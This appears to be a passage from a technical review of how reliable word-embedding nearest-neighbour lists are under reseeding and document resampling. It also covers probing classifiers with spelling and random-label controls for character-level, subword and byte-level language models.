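The letter-based method, fastText, is the least consistent of the three. Wendlandt and colleagues reported that lists of ten nearest neighbours work about as well as lists of 100, but they looked at GloVe's stability within bands of word frequency. A band's overall stability can stay the same while the ranking of the words in it changes.

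A small change in cosine can move a word past the cut-off for nearest neighbours. In one of Rettenmeier's examples, a run of word2vec ranked *relativistic* as the tenth neighbour of *momentum*, with a cosine of 0.572, and *eigenstate* as the eleventh, with 0.571. In the next run *relativistic* scored 0.564 and dropped to sixteenth place. Cosines always vary a little between runs. The cosine of *cat* and *dog* was 0.6805, 0.6840 and 0.6782 in the first three runs on the English Wikipedia. If two words' cosines with a query differ by 0.001 on average, and each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.003, the words will swap places in about 40% of runs. Low stability can therefore mean that many words are almost equally close to the query, rather than that the query's vector is poor. Printing the cosines beside the neighbours would let readers tell the difference.

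### Resampling the documents

Training again with a new random seed keeps the text fixed, so it can't show how much a list depends on the particular documents in the corpus. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, measured this on six corpora: the opinions of two US appeals courts, the sports and music pages of the *New York Times* for 2000, and two Reddit forums. They used four word-level methods and trained 50 models in each of three settings:

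- **Fixed:** every document once, always in the same order.
- **Shuffled:** every document once, in random order.
- **Bootstrap:** as many documents as the corpus contains, drawn at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.

A bootstrap sample from N documents misses any given document with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%. A word that occurs in only one document is therefore absent from 37% of the samples, and in another 26% its document appears at least twice. Antoniak and Mimno use "bursty" for words that are common in a few documents and rare elsewhere, such as the name of a defendant in a court case.

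The cosines varied more under the bootstrap than in the other two settings for all four methods, although the effect was smaller for one of them. Small corpora and long documents made the variation worse. For some query words, two lists of ten had nothing in common. One example is *pregnancy*, in skip-gram vectors trained on the opinions of the Ninth Circuit court, which come to about 20 million words:

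| Bootstrap run | Ten nearest neighbours of *pregnancy* |
|---|---|
| 1 | viability, pregnancies, abortion, abortions, fetus, gestation, surgery, expiration, sudden, fetal |
| 5 | trimester, surgery, incarceration, visit, arrival, pain, headaches, birthday, neck, tenure |
| 7 | abdomen, tenure, stepfather, wife, groin, throat, grandmother, daughter, panic, jaw |

Antoniak and Mimno note that the first list would suggest that these judges connect pregnancy with abortion, and the fifth that they connect it with prisons and family visits. The corpus is more than 20 times the size of the Penn Treebank, so a million words is not enough to guarantee stable neighbours. Their other printed example is much more stable. In GloVe vectors from the AskScience forum, *selection*, *natural*, *convergent* and *evolutionary* are among the ten nearest neighbours of *evolution* in all seven runs. The forum's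 posts average 44 words and the court's opinions 2,108, which probably accounts for part of the difference, but the two examples also use different methods.

Some earlier researchers had advised against sampling a corpus because it makes the vectors less stable. Antoniak and Mimno reply that they want to measure confidence, not produce stable vectors. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct documents, so it somewhat understates the stability of a model trained on all of them. But of the three settings, only bootstrap sampling can reveal when a list of neighbours depends on a few documents. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging the cosines over many bootstrap samples, which gave reliable results in every case they tried.

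### Other languages and very small corpora

Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2020), in *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages*, extended Wendlandt's work beyond English, using Wikipedia in 40 languages and the Bible in 97. They took samples of 100,000 sentences from each Wikipedia and left out words that occurred fewer than five times. Most of the 26 languages covered by both sources had many very unstable words. The average overlap between GloVe vectors from five different samples ranged from 0.58% in Korean to 2.46% in Vietnamese. These figures are far below Wendlandt's, probably because they cover every word with at least five occurrences and the samples contain different sentences.

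Burdick and colleagues found that changing the random seed gave roughly the same distribution of stability as changing the sample, which is convenient because a new seed is easier to arrange than a new sample. But they sampled single sentences, so sentences from one long document were spread over many samples. Their result therefore doesn't contradict that of Antoniak and Mimno, who sampled whole documents.

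They also found lower stability in languages with more prefixes and suffixes. They attribute this to such languages having many forms of each word, as in *walk*, *walked*, *walking* and *walker*, which the methods may not handle consistently. The statistical support is weak. Their regression explains 96% of the differences between languages, but it uses far more features than the 37 languages it was fitted to, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. Its average error in predicting a language left out of the fitting was 0.62 percentage points, compared with 0.86 for guessing the mean (p = 0.06).

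Dunn, Li and Sastre (2022), in *Predicting Embedding Reliability in Low-Resource Settings Using Corpus Similarity Measures*, did not find the same link with word structure in 17 languages, possibly because they used fastText, whose letter sequences connect the forms of a word. In the part of their study closest to the Penn Treebank in scale, they trained vectors on different samples of one million words from the same source, then compared the ten nearest neighbours of each of the 1,000 most common words across samples. Even for these common words, the average overlap in Italian was only 26% for tweets, 22% for web pages and 17% for Wikipedia.

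More text helped. With 90 and 100 million words, the average overlap over all languages was between 57% and 66%, depending on the source. This comparison overstates the stability of the larger corpora because the two sets of text were mostly the same. Even with 100 million words from each source, Finnish vectors from tweets and from Wikipedia agreed on only 14% of neighbours. Dunn and colleagues also report that the uniformity of a corpus predicts its stability, with an average correlation of 0.92, but each correlation seems to rest on only three points, one per source, so it is weak evidence.

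All of these experiments measured word-level vectors or sums of letter-sequence vectors. No one seems to have published a test of neighbour stability in a character-level language model, and these results don't transfer directly. In Kim's and Ling's models, a rare word has no randomly initialised vector of its own, which should make its neighbours more stable. But the shared network also starts at random and trains on only a million words, so different seeds may produce different filters.

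High stability would also be ambiguous. Ranking words by edit distance gives the same list every time, apart from ties, without any knowledge of meaning. If ten copies of Kim's model all placed *hhs* next to *his*, the error would be stable. A stability score for letter-based vectors is therefore informative only when compared with a spelling baseline.

### What billions of words change

Papadimitriou and Prince examined 339 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of two subword models, 153 of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. They compared the distances between words with grammatical classes and human ratings. Similarity in meaning emerged early. In Pythia, the correlation with SimLex-999 was near its final level within 10,000 of about 142,000 steps. The correlations with parts of speech, verb classes and dictionary tags peaked at around 15% of training. The final vectors represented similarity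 (*car* and *truck*) much better than relatedness (*car* and *road*), with correlations of 0.56 and 0.21.

Rarer words moved away from their random starting arrangement more slowly. The researchers divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups of 100 and compared each group's final arrangement with its starting one. Only the arrangement of the top 100 words no longer correlated with the start. The other groups still showed some correlation, even though their words are also common by ordinary standards, but this doesn't mean that their neighbours are random. Each occurrence moved the vectors of the less common words further than those of the most common words, but the less common words occurred far less often.

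The vectors kept moving after the measures of meaning and grammar had settled. The pairs that moved closest together after step 20,000 were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. The largest decrease in rank-based distance was 0.476, and the largest increase was 0.176. Papadimitriou and Prince suggest that the nouns and their plurals moved together as a by-product of the model learning what the words mean, since a singular and its plural mean nearly the same thing.

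In a model that stores a separate vector for each word, a singular and its plural begin as far apart as any two random vectors, and only training can bring them together. In a letter-based network, words with similar spellings begin close together, and training has to separate those with unrelated meanings. When there is too little data, a rare word's nearest neighbours therefore leave out related words in the first kind of model and include unrelated words with similar spellings in the second.

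Repeated training runs of subword models show a similar split between common and rare words. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added 45 runs to the Pythia family, with nine new seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training followed a highly consistent course overall, with a few outlying runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, took five seeds per size and compared the models' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

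KL = Σ p(s) log( p(s) / p′(s) )

where p and p′ are the probabilities that two copies give to each possible next token s. The divergence is 0 when the copies agree exactly. On frequent tokens the copies ended up close to each other. On infrequent tokens they ended further apart than they had been before training. That is less alarming than it sounds, since untrained copies agree only because each spreads its probability almost evenly. But it does mean that the models learned different things about rare tokens from the same text. Larger models came closer together late in training, while the smallest mostly did not. The experiment compared predictions and not neighbours, and none of these models reads letters.

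### The Penn Treebank

The Penn Treebank is small, old and narrow. Its text comes from the *Wall Street Journal* in 1989, according to the dataset's page on Hugging Face. It has 929,000 words for training, 73,000 for validation and 82,000 for testing, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. One placeholder replaces all rarer words, and another replaces numbers.

That leaves an average of 93 occurrences per distinct word, but the distribution is uneven. By Zipf's law, a rule of thumb that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, the word at rank r would occur about 95,000/r times. The 1,000th most common word would occur about 95 times and the 5,000th about 19 times. Nine-tenths of the vocabulary would fall below the range of 100 to 200 occurrences in which Wendlandt and colleagues still found many unstable words.

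The placeholder removes the rarest strings, including most misspellings, from the candidate vocabulary, which makes a letter-based model's neighbour lists look better. But it also hides the letters of those rare words, from which the model has the most to learn. Kim and colleagues note that their model could have used the original spellings, and that they kept the placeholder only to allow an exact comparison with earlier work.

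### Why *hhs* is near *his*

Kim and colleagues suggest that the small training set may explain why *hhs* is a neighbour of *his*. The string is very probably a genuine abbreviation and not a typo. The neighbours must come from some list of candidates, most plausibly the 10,000-word vocabulary, and a random typo would rarely occur often enough to be in it instead of being replaced by the placeholder. The text is in lower case, which turns the health department's abbreviation HHS into *hhs*, and a business newspaper would naturally mention the department. Kim and colleagues don't report how often *hhs* occurs, but a search of the public training file would show its frequency and whether it is genuine.

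Small data is one of several explanations, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What a researcher should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Too few examples of *hhs* | *hhs* leaves the list for *his* when the training text contains many more examples of it |
| Similar spelling | an untrained copy already pairs the words, and more text separates them only slowly |
| Similar use | other abbreviations that precede nouns also move towards *his* |
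| Accident of one run | *hhs* is in the list for some seeds and not for others |
| *hhs* is a hub | *hhs* is also in the lists of many unrelated words |

Spelling is the best-supported explanation, since *hhs* was already the second-nearest neighbour of *his* before the highway layers. Jozefowicz and colleagues' network, which built output vectors from letters, also had trouble separating words with similar spellings, even after training on about 800 million words, though it served a different purpose from Kim's.

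Similar use could also explain why *hhs* is near *his*, though this is less obvious. "HHS officials" and "his officials" are both ordinary phrases, so a model trained only to predict the next word might learn to treat the two words alike. The word-level model's neighbours for *his* are all possessives, which seems to count against this. But if *hhs* is rare, its vector in that model's table may not have moved close enough to theirs during training.

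The error probably came from both the shortage of data and the similarity in spelling. Spelling put the two vectors close together at the start, and a few occurrences of *hhs* were not enough to separate them. If so, more text would help only if it mentioned the department.

### More German text

Kim and colleagues ran one experiment on the size of the corpus, using German. They varied the length of the training text and the size of the vocabulary, replaced all words outside the vocabulary with the placeholder, and trained a small word-level model and a small letter-based model on each combination. The figures are the reductions in perplexity from using letters:

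| Training words | 10,000 vocabulary | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17% | 16% | 21% | – |
| 5 million | 8% | 14% | 16% | 21% |
| 10 million | 9% | 9% | 12% | 15% |
| 25 million | 9% | 8% | 9% | 10% |

The advantage falls from 16–21% at one million words to 8–10% at 25 million. The average number of occurrences per vocabulary word explains most of this pattern. Three combinations of text length and vocabulary size have 100 occurrences per word: one million words with a vocabulary of 10,000, five million with 50,000, and ten million with 100,000. Their advantages are similar, at 17%, 16% and 15%, despite the tenfold difference in text length. The advantage is 21% with 20 occurrences per word, and 8% or 9% in every combination with 400 or more.

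This fits the argument about updates, since letters help most when the table has had little chance to learn each word. Their advantage shrinks as examples accumulate, but it stays at 8–9% between 400 and 2,500 occurrences per word. German's many inflected forms and compounds may explain the remaining advantage, but the experiment can't show that.

The pattern may not hold from one corpus to another. In English, the small letter-based model reduced perplexity by about 5% on the Penn Treebank and by about 8% on a 20-million-word corpus with a vocabulary of 60,000, even though the larger corpus has more occurrences per word. The two corpora also contain different text, so the comparison is loose. In Vania and Lopez's Czech runs, letter-based models did not clearly benefit from more text, but those runs have a separate problem because the list of words the models could predict was fixed.

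These experiments show that a word-level model needs more text than a letter-based one to predict equally well. They include no neighbour lists, so they don't show whether the letter-based model's neighbours become more sensible as the text grows. Kim and colleagues could have checked this by printing the list for one word, such as the German *sein* ("his"), at each of the four training-set sizes.

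### Four kinds of noise

Real text contains strings that aren't ordinary words, and they affect neighbour lists in different ways.

In a character-level model, misspellings such as *increasd* can crowd other words out of a neighbour list. The same closeness is useful for cleaning up text, as Kim and colleagues suggest for *loooook*. In a lookup table, a misspelling gets few updates, so its neighbours are more or less random and it seldom appears in the correct word's list. A frequency cut-off removes most misspellings from both kinds of list.

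Abbreviations are harder to filter, because some are common. Their letters reveal little about their meaning, and since they are short, many unrelated words are only one or two edits away. Vania and Lopez's letter-based model, for instance, gave *mtn* as a neighbour of *man*. Lower-casing also turns the World Health Organization's WHO into *who*, so a model with one vector per spelling has to use the same one for two unrelated words.

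Markup, such as formatting codes left over from web pages, is often very frequent and always appears in the same surroundings. It gets many updates, so its neighbours are probably stable, but they reflect the page template rather than the language. A frequency cut-off does not remove it. The Penn Treebank's placeholders are a milder case. The placeholder for rare words stands for thousands of different words, so its vector blends all their contexts and may be moderately close to many others. It is better to exclude such strings from the candidates by name.

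A single dominant document is the hardest kind of noise to notice because it leaves no strange strings. If one long article supplies most of the occurrences of a word, the word's neighbours will come from that article's subject. New seeds won't expose the problem, because every run trains on the same article, but resampling whole documents will. If the list of neighbours is stable when single sentences are resampled but unstable when whole documents are, the list depends on a few documents.

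### A procedure for small corpora

A researcher who wants to publish neighbour lists from a small character-level model could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the query words before training, by drawing them at random from several frequency bands. Add some whose spelling suggests the wrong meaning, and publish all the lists.
2. Train the model with at least five seeds, and preferably ten, on the full text.
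3. Train ten more copies on bootstrap samples of whole documents. Keep the candidate vocabulary the same throughout, which a letter-based model allows because it can compute a vector even for a word that a sample lacks.
4. Average the cosines over the runs, and not the vectors. As Rettenmeier explains, each run orients its vectors differently, so a coordinate in one run has no counterpart in another, whereas cosines are comparable.
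5. Print each neighbour's number of occurrences, its average cosine and the number of runs in which it was among the nearest ten.

With invented figures, part of the entry for *his* might look like this:

| Neighbour of *his* | Occurrences | Average cosine | In the top ten, same text | In the top ten, resampled documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *their* | 2,000 | 0.71 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| *this* | 2,200 | 0.68 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
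| *hhs* | 15 | 0.66 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Here *hhs* would be a rare word whose position depends on a few articles. *This* would be a stable neighbour, but its spelling could explain the stability. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a neighbour appears, since one that appears in six of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

Repeated training would have taken a modest amount of computing time. Kim and colleagues' large model processed 1,500 words per second on the graphics processors of 2015, so 25 passes through the Penn Treebank would have taken about 4.3 hours, and twenty such runs three and a half days on a single processor.

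## Trained classifiers with controls for spelling

Training more copies of a model makes its neighbour lists more reliable, but a list still reflects only whatever dominates the cosine. A trained classifier can detect information that barely affects the cosine at all:

1. Freeze the language model, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Feed it a word letter by letter and record its hidden state h, a list of perhaps 1,024 numbers, after the last letter.
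3. Train a small classifier on the states of some labelled words and measure its accuracy on others.

To tell verbs from nouns, the usual choice is logistic regression, which computes

Pr(verb) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

and learns only the weights w and the constant b.

Suppose one of the 1,024 coordinates is +1 for every verb and −1 for every noun, and the others vary randomly between words with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Agreeing on that coordinate adds about 0.001 to the cosine between two verbs, but the others typically shift it up or down by about 0.03. A verb's neighbour list would therefore contain almost as many nouns as verbs, even though a classifier that used only that coordinate would be right every time.

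The classifier still has to find that coordinate. If it compared the average of ten verbs with the average of ten nouns, it would label only about 56% of new words correctly, because chance differences in the other 1,023 coordinates would outweigh the useful one. So if a classifier trained on twenty words is highly accurate, the property is fairly prominent, though not necessarily prominent enough to determine the nearest neighbours.

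In real models, the general difference between nouns and verbs is small compared with the differences between words. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 78 English words that can be nouns or verbs, such as *walk*, in six subword models, averaging each word's states separately for its noun and verb uses. Word identity accounted for 66% to 85% of the variation among these averages, and the general noun-verb difference for only 4% to 8%. The rest was specific to combinations of word and class, such as *walk* as a verb. Even with the general difference removed, a logistic classifier could tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90% accuracy in one large model and 94% in another, compared with about 50% when the labels were shuffled.

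### Nouns and verbs with the same ending

Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, used classifiers to study character-level models trained on text without spaces. The training text was lower-cased Wikipedia (819 million words of German, 463 million of Italian and 2.3 billion of English), with the spaces removed but the punctuation kept. That is hundreds of times more text than the million words behind Kim's and Ling's English neighbour lists. The main model was an LSTM. They compared it with a simpler recurrent network (RNN), which has no gates to protect its memory, and with a word-level LSTM that had a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

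A classifier might separate nouns from verbs by their endings alone. To prevent this, Hahn and Baroni chose 500 nouns and 500 verbs for each language, all with the same ending. The German words end in *-en*, like *Westen* ("west") and *stehen* ("to stand"), and the Italian ones in *-re*, like *autore* ("author") and *dire* ("to say"). Hahn and Baroni trained the classifier on ten nouns and ten verbs, then had it label the other 980 words. They repeated this 100 times with different training words.

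The other letters could still indicate the class, so they added a control. They trained an LSTM autoencoder on Wikipedia words in isolation. An autoencoder compresses its input into a hidden state and then reconstructs the input from it. Its states should capture spelling, but it had no access to the contexts in which the words occur.

| Source of the vectors | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
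| Autoencoder | 65.1% | 82.8% |
| Wordless RNN | 82.0% | 91.9% |
| Wordless LSTM | 89.0% | 95.0% |
| Word-level LSTM, guessing on words outside its vocabulary | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| Word-level LSTM, only words in its vocabulary | 97.4% | 96.0% |

The autoencoder's 82.8% in Italian shows that many spelling clues remained after the matching. Italian infinitives end in *-are*, *-ere* or *-ire*, while many nouns in *-re* end in *-ore*, like *autore*, so the vowel before *-re* probably helped a lot. The wordless LSTM made about 70% fewer errors than the autoencoder in both languages.

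The most natural explanation for this gap is that the wordless LSTM learned how words are used. But the autoencoder is an imperfect control. It has to preserve every letter, but nothing in its training encourages it to arrange its states so that a linear classifier can separate nouns from verbs. Some of the language model's lead could therefore come from storing the same spelling clues in a form the classifier can use more easily. All the test words also came from the language model's training text, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could classify a word that wasn't in that text. The word-level model scored low in the fifth row because 92.3% of the German words and 69.4% of the Italian ones were outside its vocabulary.

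### Plurals with endings the classifier never saw

German forms plurals in several ways, which allowed a stricter test. Hahn and Baroni trained a classifier to tell singular from plural using only nouns that add *-n*, *-s* or *-e*, such as *Radio* and *Radios*. It trained on 15 singulars and 15 plurals from each group. They then tested it on plurals in *-r*, such as *Lied* and *Lieder* ("song"), and on plurals that change only a vowel, such as *Apfel* and *Äpfel* ("apple"). Plurals tend to be longer than singulars and often end in *-e*, so they balanced the training words for both features. The scores are averages over 200 random draws:

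| Source of the vectors | New nouns in *-n*, *-s*, *-e* | Plurals in *-r* | Vowel change only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 61.4% | 50.7% | 51.9% |
| Wordless RNN | 65.4% | 59.8% | 56.7% |
| Wordless LSTM | 71.5% | 78.8% | 60.8% |
| Word-level LSTM, words in its vocabulary | 97.1% | 90.7% | 97.5% |

The autoencoder's score falls to chance on both new kinds of plural, as expected if a classifier can't generalise from *-s* to *-r* by spelling alone. The wordless LSTM's 78.8% on *-r* is therefore good evidence that it represents plurals partly independently of their endings.

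The evidence from vowel changes is weaker. Hahn and Baroni give a standard error of 0.6 points for the 60.8%, but that reflects only the choice of training words. The test set had 38 nouns in two forms each, and a different set of 38 could easily have moved the score by five points. They conclude that the model represents number somewhat abstractly but not fully independently of spelling, which seems right. The word-level model did much better on words in its vocabulary, perhaps because its vectors are not based on spelling.

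### Grammar and meaning without a word list

Hahn and Baroni also compared the probabilities that the models gave to correct and incorrect versions of a phrase. These tests measure the models' predictions directly, without a classifier. The versions generally had the same number of letters, because each extra letter lowers a phrase's total probability.

One test used the gender of German nouns. Of the articles *der*, *die* and *das*, only *der* fits before *sehr rote Baum* ("very red tree"), and neither *sehr* nor *rote* reveals this. The baseline chose whichever article most often preceded the rest of the phrase in the training text. It did about as well as the wordless LSTM when the noun came straight after the article, but it fell to chance (33%) when an adjective came between them, while the LSTM still tracked the gender. On a similar test of grammatical case, the LSTM's accuracy stayed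 well above 80% with three words in between. The RNN's accuracy dropped to chance on gender and fell considerably on case.

In Italian, the models had to match an article with a noun, as in *il congeniale candidato* and *la congeniale candidata* ("the congenial candidate", masculine and feminine). Over 15,005 pairs, the wordless LSTM was right on 93.1%, the RNN on 79.2% and the word-level model on 97.4%. A network could pass this test by learning that *la* makes a final *-a* more likely in the word after next, without storing anything about the noun. German gender is a harder test because a noun like *Baum* has no ending that marks it as masculine.

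The test that came closest to measuring meaning used a published set of English sentences, each with a gap and five possible words. For "Was she his ___, his friend, or his mistress?" the choices are *client*, *musings*, *discomfiture*, *choice* and *opportunity*. The sentences come from Sherlock Holmes novels, so Hahn and Baroni retrained their models on 41 million words of nineteenth-century fiction, again without spaces. The character-level LSTM chose correctly 59.0% of the time and the RNN 24.0%, compared with 20% for guessing. Their word-level model scored 63.3%, and an earlier skip-gram model scored 48.0%.

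This is better evidence of meaning than the neighbour lists. The spelling of *client* doesn't reveal that it refers to a person, and the five choices are balanced for frequency, so a model that had learned only spelling would score close to 20%. However, some choices may be easier to reject on grammar than on meaning, and the model may rely on which words tend to occur together. For this reason, Hahn and Baroni describe the test as one of shallow word-level semantics.

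### Units that respond to boundaries

A model that reads unbroken text has to work out where words end, and a single hidden unit can carry much of this information. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, found such a unit in a small character-level model with 256 hidden units, trained on about 7 million characters of English Wikipedia with the spaces left in. They fed the training text back through the model and recorded which inputs activated each unit most. About 40 units had recognisable patterns, including one that responded to closing punctuation. Another peaked at the ends of words and also inside them, after *it* in *its* and after *according* in *accordingly*.

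Kementchedjhieva and Lopez suggest that this "word unit" marks the end of a familiar string, which may or may not be the end of the word. They argue that it doesn't just predict the next space, because its activation had a correlation of only 0.08 with the probability that the model gave to a space.

To test this further, they trained a second network on the frozen model's states to split words into morphemes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted boundaries that are right with the share of true boundaries found, was 53.3 out of 100. An earlier system that also used the letters to the right had reached 86.5. The second network scored 68.9 at boundaries that could also end a word, as in *drink|ing*, but 27.6 at boundaries that could not, as in *dis|like*. They infer that the model learns morpheme boundaries mainly by analogy with word boundaries. This is easy in English because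 many stems are also words.

They cautioned that they may have been lucky to find such a clear unit, because another random start could produce a different model. Hahn and Baroni then found similar units in all three of their languages, although their models had no spaces to predict. Across 10,000 positions in the text, the best unit's correlation with word endings was 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian. They missed these units in an early version of the analysis because they required a correlation of at least 0.70.

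They next trained a classifier with a single parameter, a threshold on that unit's activation. On ordinary English text it had an F1 score of 87.7, against 93.0 for a classifier that used the whole hidden layer. A stricter test used equal numbers of boundary and non-boundary positions, so that guessing would give 50% accuracy, and tested the classifiers on words that weren't in the training data. The single-unit classifier's accuracy was 77.5% in English, 80.8% in German and 75.5% in Italian, compared with 90.0% in English, 79.7% in German and 82.9% in Italian for the full-layer classifier.

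The German unit mistakenly divides *Hauptaufgabe* ("main task") into *haupt*, *auf* and *gabe*, and it often splits *sie* ("she") off *sieben* ("seven"). Of its 30 most common missed boundaries, 24 were inside frequent sequences such as *bis zu* ("up to"). So the unit seems to respond to familiar chunks of several sizes, as Kementchedjhieva and Lopez had suggested.

### Choosing suffixes for invented words

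English suffixes are selective. *-ment* attaches to verbs, as in *containment*, and *-hood* to nouns, as in *nationhood*. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez tested whether their model respects these limits, using invented words such as *cosmony* and *underspire*, so that it couldn't succeed by remembering combinations. For a base such as *edit*, the probability of a suffix is the product of the probabilities of its letters:

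p(ion | edit) = p(i | edit) × p(o | editi) × p(n | editio)

They averaged this separately over the invented nouns, verbs and adjectives and checked which group gave each suffix the highest probability. It was the right group for 11 of the 19 suffixes, or 58%, although the paper gives the share as almost 70%. *-ment* was more than twice as probable after verbs as after nouns or adjectives. Choosing among the three groups at random would get about six suffixes right on average, and 11 or more only about 2% of the time, assuming the suffixes are independent.

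The suffix *-ion* attaches to verbs, but the model gave it higher probability after nouns. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez attribute this to the training text, where they counted 18,945 words in *-ion* but estimated only 9,755 occurrences of the bases without it. In that text, *populat* is usually followed by *-ion*, so the model seems to treat the base as a noun.

Invented words have no official part of speech, so the researchers assigned one with a classifier they had trained on the same model's states. The model's predictions agreed with these labels, which links the classifier's output to the model's behaviour. The experiment does not show that the model assigns these words the class an English speaker would.

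### Random labels and memorised words

The classifier that assigned those parts of speech was an LSTM trained on 80% of an English corpus with hand-checked grammatical labels. It labelled 87.1% of words correctly in context. With that much capacity and data, it may have learned a lot of English grammar from its training instead of finding it in the language model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They give every distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of classifier to predict it. The labels have no pattern, so the classifier can succeed only by memorising words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. Their vectors came from ELMo's first LSTM layer, and the task was to choose among 45 parts of speech in the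 Penn Treebank:

| Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest classifier learned almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real task and made the classifier much more selective.

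Hewitt and Liang also put an untrained LSTM on top of the word vectors that ELMo builds from letters. A linear classifier reached 96.3% accuracy on the untrained LSTM's states and 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained one, which suggests that the classifier relied much more on word identity in the untrained one.

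By these standards, the noun and verb experiment is well designed. It used a linear classifier and twenty training words, and Hewitt and Liang found that smaller training sets increased selectivity for parts of speech. Because the test words were not in the training set, random labels would give 50% accuracy by construction, since the random label of *Westen* would not help predict that of *stehen*. But the autoencoder would pass this check too, with a selectivity of 15 points in German and 33 in Italian that comes entirely from spelling. Random labels test whether a classifier memorises individual words, not whether it uses regular spelling patterns, so a study of a character-level model also needs a spelling control.

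Holding out words has a similar weakness. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), a study of subword models, acknowledges that its held-out words can share their last token with training words, so part of its result may reflect the token rather than the spelling. It suggests splitting the data by token. The equivalent for a character-level model is to hold out whole endings, as the German plural test did.

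Researchers disagree about how to interpret selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is relatively trivial, because looking up the training labels solves it best, with no learned parameters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the vectors came from a randomly initialised model. So selectivity depends on how easily a classifier can identify words from the vectors, as well as on the classifier's capacity. Both points are reasons to compare selectivity only between similar vectors, and the second applies to the comparison of ELMo with its untrained copy. The method is still standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied it to 25 subword models and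 again found that linear classifiers were more selective than those with a hidden layer.

### Information that a model never uses

A classifier can also find information that a model encodes but does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version, they kept only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A classifier could still predict the tense of new sentences from one network's states with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%.

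Most of this came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance. In an artificial version of the task, the network compared the first letters of two strings of *a* and *b*, and the researchers inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a classifier could detect it from the network's states well above chance.

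*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests more directly whether a model uses a property, by removing the property from the model's states and measuring how its predictions change. It found that high classifier accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property.

This objection is weaker against the wordless models because they were trained to predict text, and knowing whether a word is a noun or a verb helps with that. The German gender and case tests also show that the LSTM's predictions depend on grammatical information. But neither study removed the noun and verb information from its model. A researcher could delete the direction that the classifier uses and check whether this harms predictions after nouns and verbs more than deleting a random direction does.

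### Predicting the vectors from known properties

Accuracy also doesn't reveal how much of a vector a property accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual direction and predict a model's vectors from known properties of the input, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They measure the error as

unexplained variance = (squared error of the prediction) / (total variance of the vectors)

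Then they leave out one group of properties, fit the regression again and record how much the unexplained variance rises. In an invented example, all the properties together leave 40% of the variance unexplained, and leaving out word class raises this to 41%. Word class therefore explains one percentage point of the variance that the other properties cannot. This method avoids double-counting information shared by overlapping properties, such as spelling and grammar.

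In a speech model that Shen and colleagues had tuned to recognise speakers, a classifier could identify speech sounds from the top layers more accurately than the baseline. But leaving the sounds out of the regression barely changed the unexplained variance, because those layers almost exclusively represented the speaker. In BERT, word vectors and syntax each made a unique contribution, and word vectors contributed more. The method's authors acknowledge that it can't show that a model uses a property, that it misses nonlinear relationships, and that a property represented by more numbers or in richer detail tends to look more important.

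The experiments covered speech models and BERT, but the method would also suit a character-level model. A researcher could predict the LSTM's state after each word from the word's letter sequences, its part of speech and a vector for its meaning, then leave out each group of predictors in turn. Shen and colleagues used fastText, which builds its vectors partly from letter sequences, so the analysis would attribute some of the effect of meaning to spelling, or the reverse. Vectors with no access to letters, such as those Pimentel and colleagues chose for their study of form and meaning, would keep spelling and meaning separate.

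## Spelling in subword models and word structure in byte-level models

A character-level model receives a word's spelling, so controls like Hahn and Baroni's autoencoder help to show what else it has learned. A subword model receives *cats* as an index number, so any spelling information in its vectors must have come from training. A byte-level model has to form any word-like units itself, because its input has no units larger than a byte. Work from 2021 to 2026 found signs of spelling information in subword models and word structure in byte-level models, although several of the effects shrank or vanished once researchers added controls.

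### Letters in token vectors

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a small character-level language model to spell a token (one of a subword model's chunks) from its vector alone. Given the vector for *cats*, it should produce *c*, *a*, *t* and *s*. They used the vectors in each subword model's lookup table, which are the same in every sentence. The tables of RoBERTa and GPT-2 held enough information for it to spell up to a third of the vocabulary.

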